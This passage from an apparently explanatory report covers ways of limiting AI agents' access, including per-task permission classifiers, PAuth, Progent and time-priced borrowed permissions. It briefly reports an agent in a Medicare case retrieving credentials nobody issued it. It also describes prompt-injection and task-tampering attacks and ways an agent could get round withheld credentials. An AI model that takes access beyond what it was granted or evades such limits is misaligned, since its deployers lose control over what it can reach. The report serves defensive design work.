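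Noyan also tested three rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules changed nothing when used with the small classifier, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair. A check that waits until the agent tries to use the second permission could allow those 56 tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

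The evaluation includes no attacks and does not measure delay directly. Delay matters less here than for the inline checks described earlier, which run at every call, because the classifier runs only once per task.

### Authorising one exact operation

An agent with permission to create drafts can still create them for any amount and any supplier. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer OAuth permissions cannot solve this. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the permitted amount depends on the balance, which nobody knew when the user gave consent. The paper's system, PAuth, authorises the operation together with its arguments.

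The user submits the task to each server involved. Each server uses a language model once to translate the task into a formula for the call it expects. When a server returns a value, such as a balance, it signs the value together with a record of how it was produced. The next server compares the agent's call with its own formula and asks the user about any call that doesn't match.

For example, a user wants to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. If Citi returns a signed balance of $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It rejects a payment of $101 or a payment of $100 to anyone else.

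Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 harmful calls, in which they had changed an argument, swapped a tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted every task and blocked every harmful call. Even if the harmful calls were a random sample, PAuth could still miss up to about 0.5% of such calls (3 / 634). By the same calculation, it could wrongly deny up to about 3% of legitimate tasks. The researchers designed the harmful calls themselves, so other kinds of attack might succeed more often.

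PAuth works only if the translation is correct, servers report their own data accurately and users read each task before they submit it. For the accounts agent, the database and the accounting system would both have to support PAuth. The model also reads the amount from the invoice, and although the mail server can authenticate that document, it can't confirm that the model read it correctly.

Three other systems enforce narrower access without this exchange of signed values:

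- Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a policy, which can allow the call, deny it or substitute an alternative. It can narrow the policy automatically, but widening it requires approval. Once the accounts agent has read an invoice, such a policy could restrict drafts to that supplier.
- MiniScope works out a hierarchy of permissions and limits the agent to those the task requires. In such a hierarchy, reading one message would rank below reading the whole mailbox.
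- AgenTRIM first reconstructs and verifies what an agent's tools can do. During the task, it filters the tools at each step, so the accounts agent might see the draft tool only after looking up a supplier. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which tool outputs contain hidden attacks.

Sharma and colleagues put Progent in a different category from PAuth because an administrator writes Progent's policies in advance. A general limit of $500 would let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. This criticism is fair for fixed limits, but less fair for a policy that tightens during the task.

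### Access that grows and shrinks

All these systems have trouble when nobody can predict an agent's next task. Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege in October 2026. Under their scheme, an agent starts with a small permanent set of permissions and can borrow others from a larger set that its owner has approved. Some combinations of permissions are always forbidden. Each loan has a time limit and a price, and when the agent's budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every permission the agent has borrowed.

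The idea of assigning a risk value to access dates back to at least 2004, when the JASON group, which advised the American intelligence community, proposed risk tokens for human employees. One token represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. People would have found it tiresome to consider this risk value before every action, but software can do it each time.

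The October proposal charges an agent 1 unit a minute for read access, 3 for write access and 9 for administrative access. It multiplies the charge as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, and raises it with repeated requests. In one simulated task, a coding agent repairing a program borrows read access first, adds write access when it knows the fix, and returns both when it is done, which uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and kept write access active more than three times as long.

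In the second simulation, a malicious instruction makes the agent collect its user's private code. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories, but a ninth would exceed its remaining budget. It can't publish anything, because its session has already handled private data and text from strangers, and the rules forbid combining these with publishing. The session's history still counts after the agent loses access to the data.

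The budget sets a firm upper limit on an agent's access. An agent that starts with a full budget of 600 units and receives 5 more each minute can spend at most 900 units in an hour, enough to hold 15 read permissions for the whole hour at the lowest rate. The limit does not apply to harm, since an agent can disclose a file within seconds. The simulation only illustrates the design. Parkinson and colleagues chose its numbers to make the behaviour visible and have not yet tested the system with real agents.

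As under Meta's Rule of Two, the accounts agent would run into a forbidden combination on every invoice. One solution is to split the job between two sessions. The first would read the invoice and pass on only the supplier's number and the amount. A trusted program would check these two fields, and then a second session that never saw the invoice would create the draft.

### Telling an agent how powerful its tools are

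Prices steer an agent only if the model responds to them. In their tool-selection experiment, Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description stating its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They enforced nothing, so the agents could ignore the notes. The eight models worked on the same simulated tasks as before.

The largest reduction was in one model, where the notes halved the rate of premature use of powerful tools, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. Notes of the same form about response times had no such effect, so the models were reacting to the information about access and not just to extra text. On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones.

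Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. With both the notes and the instruction, the share of tasks that agents completed without any powerful tool rose on seven of the eight models. In the best case it rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Almost half of the tasks were still either unfinished or finished with more power than necessary, so notes are easy to add but can't replace enforcement.

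A company would also need someone it trusts to write the notes, because a tool's supplier could understate what the tool can do. Even honest raters can disagree about the type of access a tool has. An independent rater agreed with the researchers on 82% of 150 tools, and in most of the other cases chose "administer" where the researchers had chosen "write".

### Tasks that are unclear or change midway

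An instruction such as "Triage these tickets" doesn't specify which tickets the agent may close or whom it may e-mail. Sharma and colleagues consider this ambiguity a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much access even when the task is clear. They suggest that the agent restate the task and the user confirm it. They are right about OAuth, but their test results apply only to clear tasks, and employees often write unclear ones. Surapani and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to influence the task's wording and so obtain a broader permission.

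An agent's access needs can also change during a task. A coding agent may find that the fault is in a second repository, which neither the user nor a classifier could have known from the request. The agent then has to ask for access to that repository, and the company has to decide who answers such requests.

If a person has to review every request, an organisation that runs 1,000 tasks a day would get at least 230 requests a day at Noyan's rate of 23%. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that a reviewer who receives that many is unlikely to examine them well. People who tire of the requests may also choose "remember my approval", which brings back standing access.

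It therefore makes sense to grant low-risk requests automatically within limits the owner has set in advance, and to keep human approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Combining requests also makes suspicious ones easier to spot. In the simulated attack on private code, the owner receives one question about 22 private repositories during a task that only involved summarising issues, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate questions about one repository each. The explanation should come from the issuer's own records, because an attacker may control what the agent writes.

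### Applications with only coarse permissions

Some older applications offer only full access or none. A company can put a narrow tool in front of such an application, for example a small program that logs in with the full account but only lets the agent look up suppliers. The agent never receives the account's password, but the program holds it and so still has more access than the task needs. The company therefore has to protect the program and keep it up to date.

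Predicting a task's needs more accurately doesn't help if the permission itself is too broad. In Noyan's test, permission to read the database caused 34% of the remaining weighted excess. It covered both harmless and confidential tables, so the classifier had to grant access to both or neither. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier. Some newer services already allow this. GitHub, for instance, can issue an application tokens that last an hour and work only for named repositories.

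### Whether withheld credentials protect against any agent

Noyan claims that a credential the agent doesn't have "cannot be misused regardless of the agent's reasoning or evasion sophistication." This is true of that one credential almost by definition. It does not follow that the agent can't reach the data behind it, and the evaluation did not test this, because all of its tasks were legitimate. The broader protection needs several assumptions:

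- The agent can't find another copy of the credential or another way in. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case retrieved credentials during its task, although nobody had issued them to it.
- The tools hold no broad credentials of their own that the agent can exploit.
- The agent can't persuade a colleague or another agent with more access to act for it.
- The issuer, the classifier and the program that starts the agents work correctly, and the agent can't break into them.
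- The task description is honest. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker has altered the description.

A more capable agent is likely to be better at finding forgotten passwords, exploiting software faults and persuading people. The first four assumptions therefore become harder to satisfy as agents improve, and the protection weakens. Withholding credentials is still worthwhile, because an agent without a valid token has to find a way around the limit.

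Noyan also argues that the classifier can stay small as agents become more capable, because it reads the user's request and does not judge the agent's behaviour. This is convincing when a person writes the request, but when a main agent writes tasks for its sub-agents, the classifier reads text from the kind of system it is supposed to limit. The accounts agent has a similar weakness if the task description includes the invoice's text. The company can avoid this weakness by using a fixed description, such as "process one supplier invoice", and keeping the invoice away from the classifier.

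A company can check the first two assumptions by running a harmless test program in the agent's place, with the same credentials and connections. If the program can read a test record that the task doesn't need, the limits have a gap.

### Who has to set the limits

The agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the cloud platform each control different parts of its access. Developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's permanent identity, and decide which actions the agent may never take. They should also have the system check each tool call before it runs and limit the number of calls, so that attempts to gain more access can be detected.

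The company deploying the agent knows which mailbox and suppliers the agent needs, so the company has to adapt the limits to its own systems. It should also decide which actions outside those limits require new authorisation, and avoid running the agent with administrator rights on a machine. The cloud platform provides an isolated environment that restricts access to files and the network, and the other limits rely on this environment.

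A developer that sells the agent as a finished product on its own service should enforce the isolation. If a company installs the agent itself, the company and its cloud platform should enforce it. The IT department that built the accounts agent is both developer and deployer, so the isolated environment is the only part that someone else can supply.
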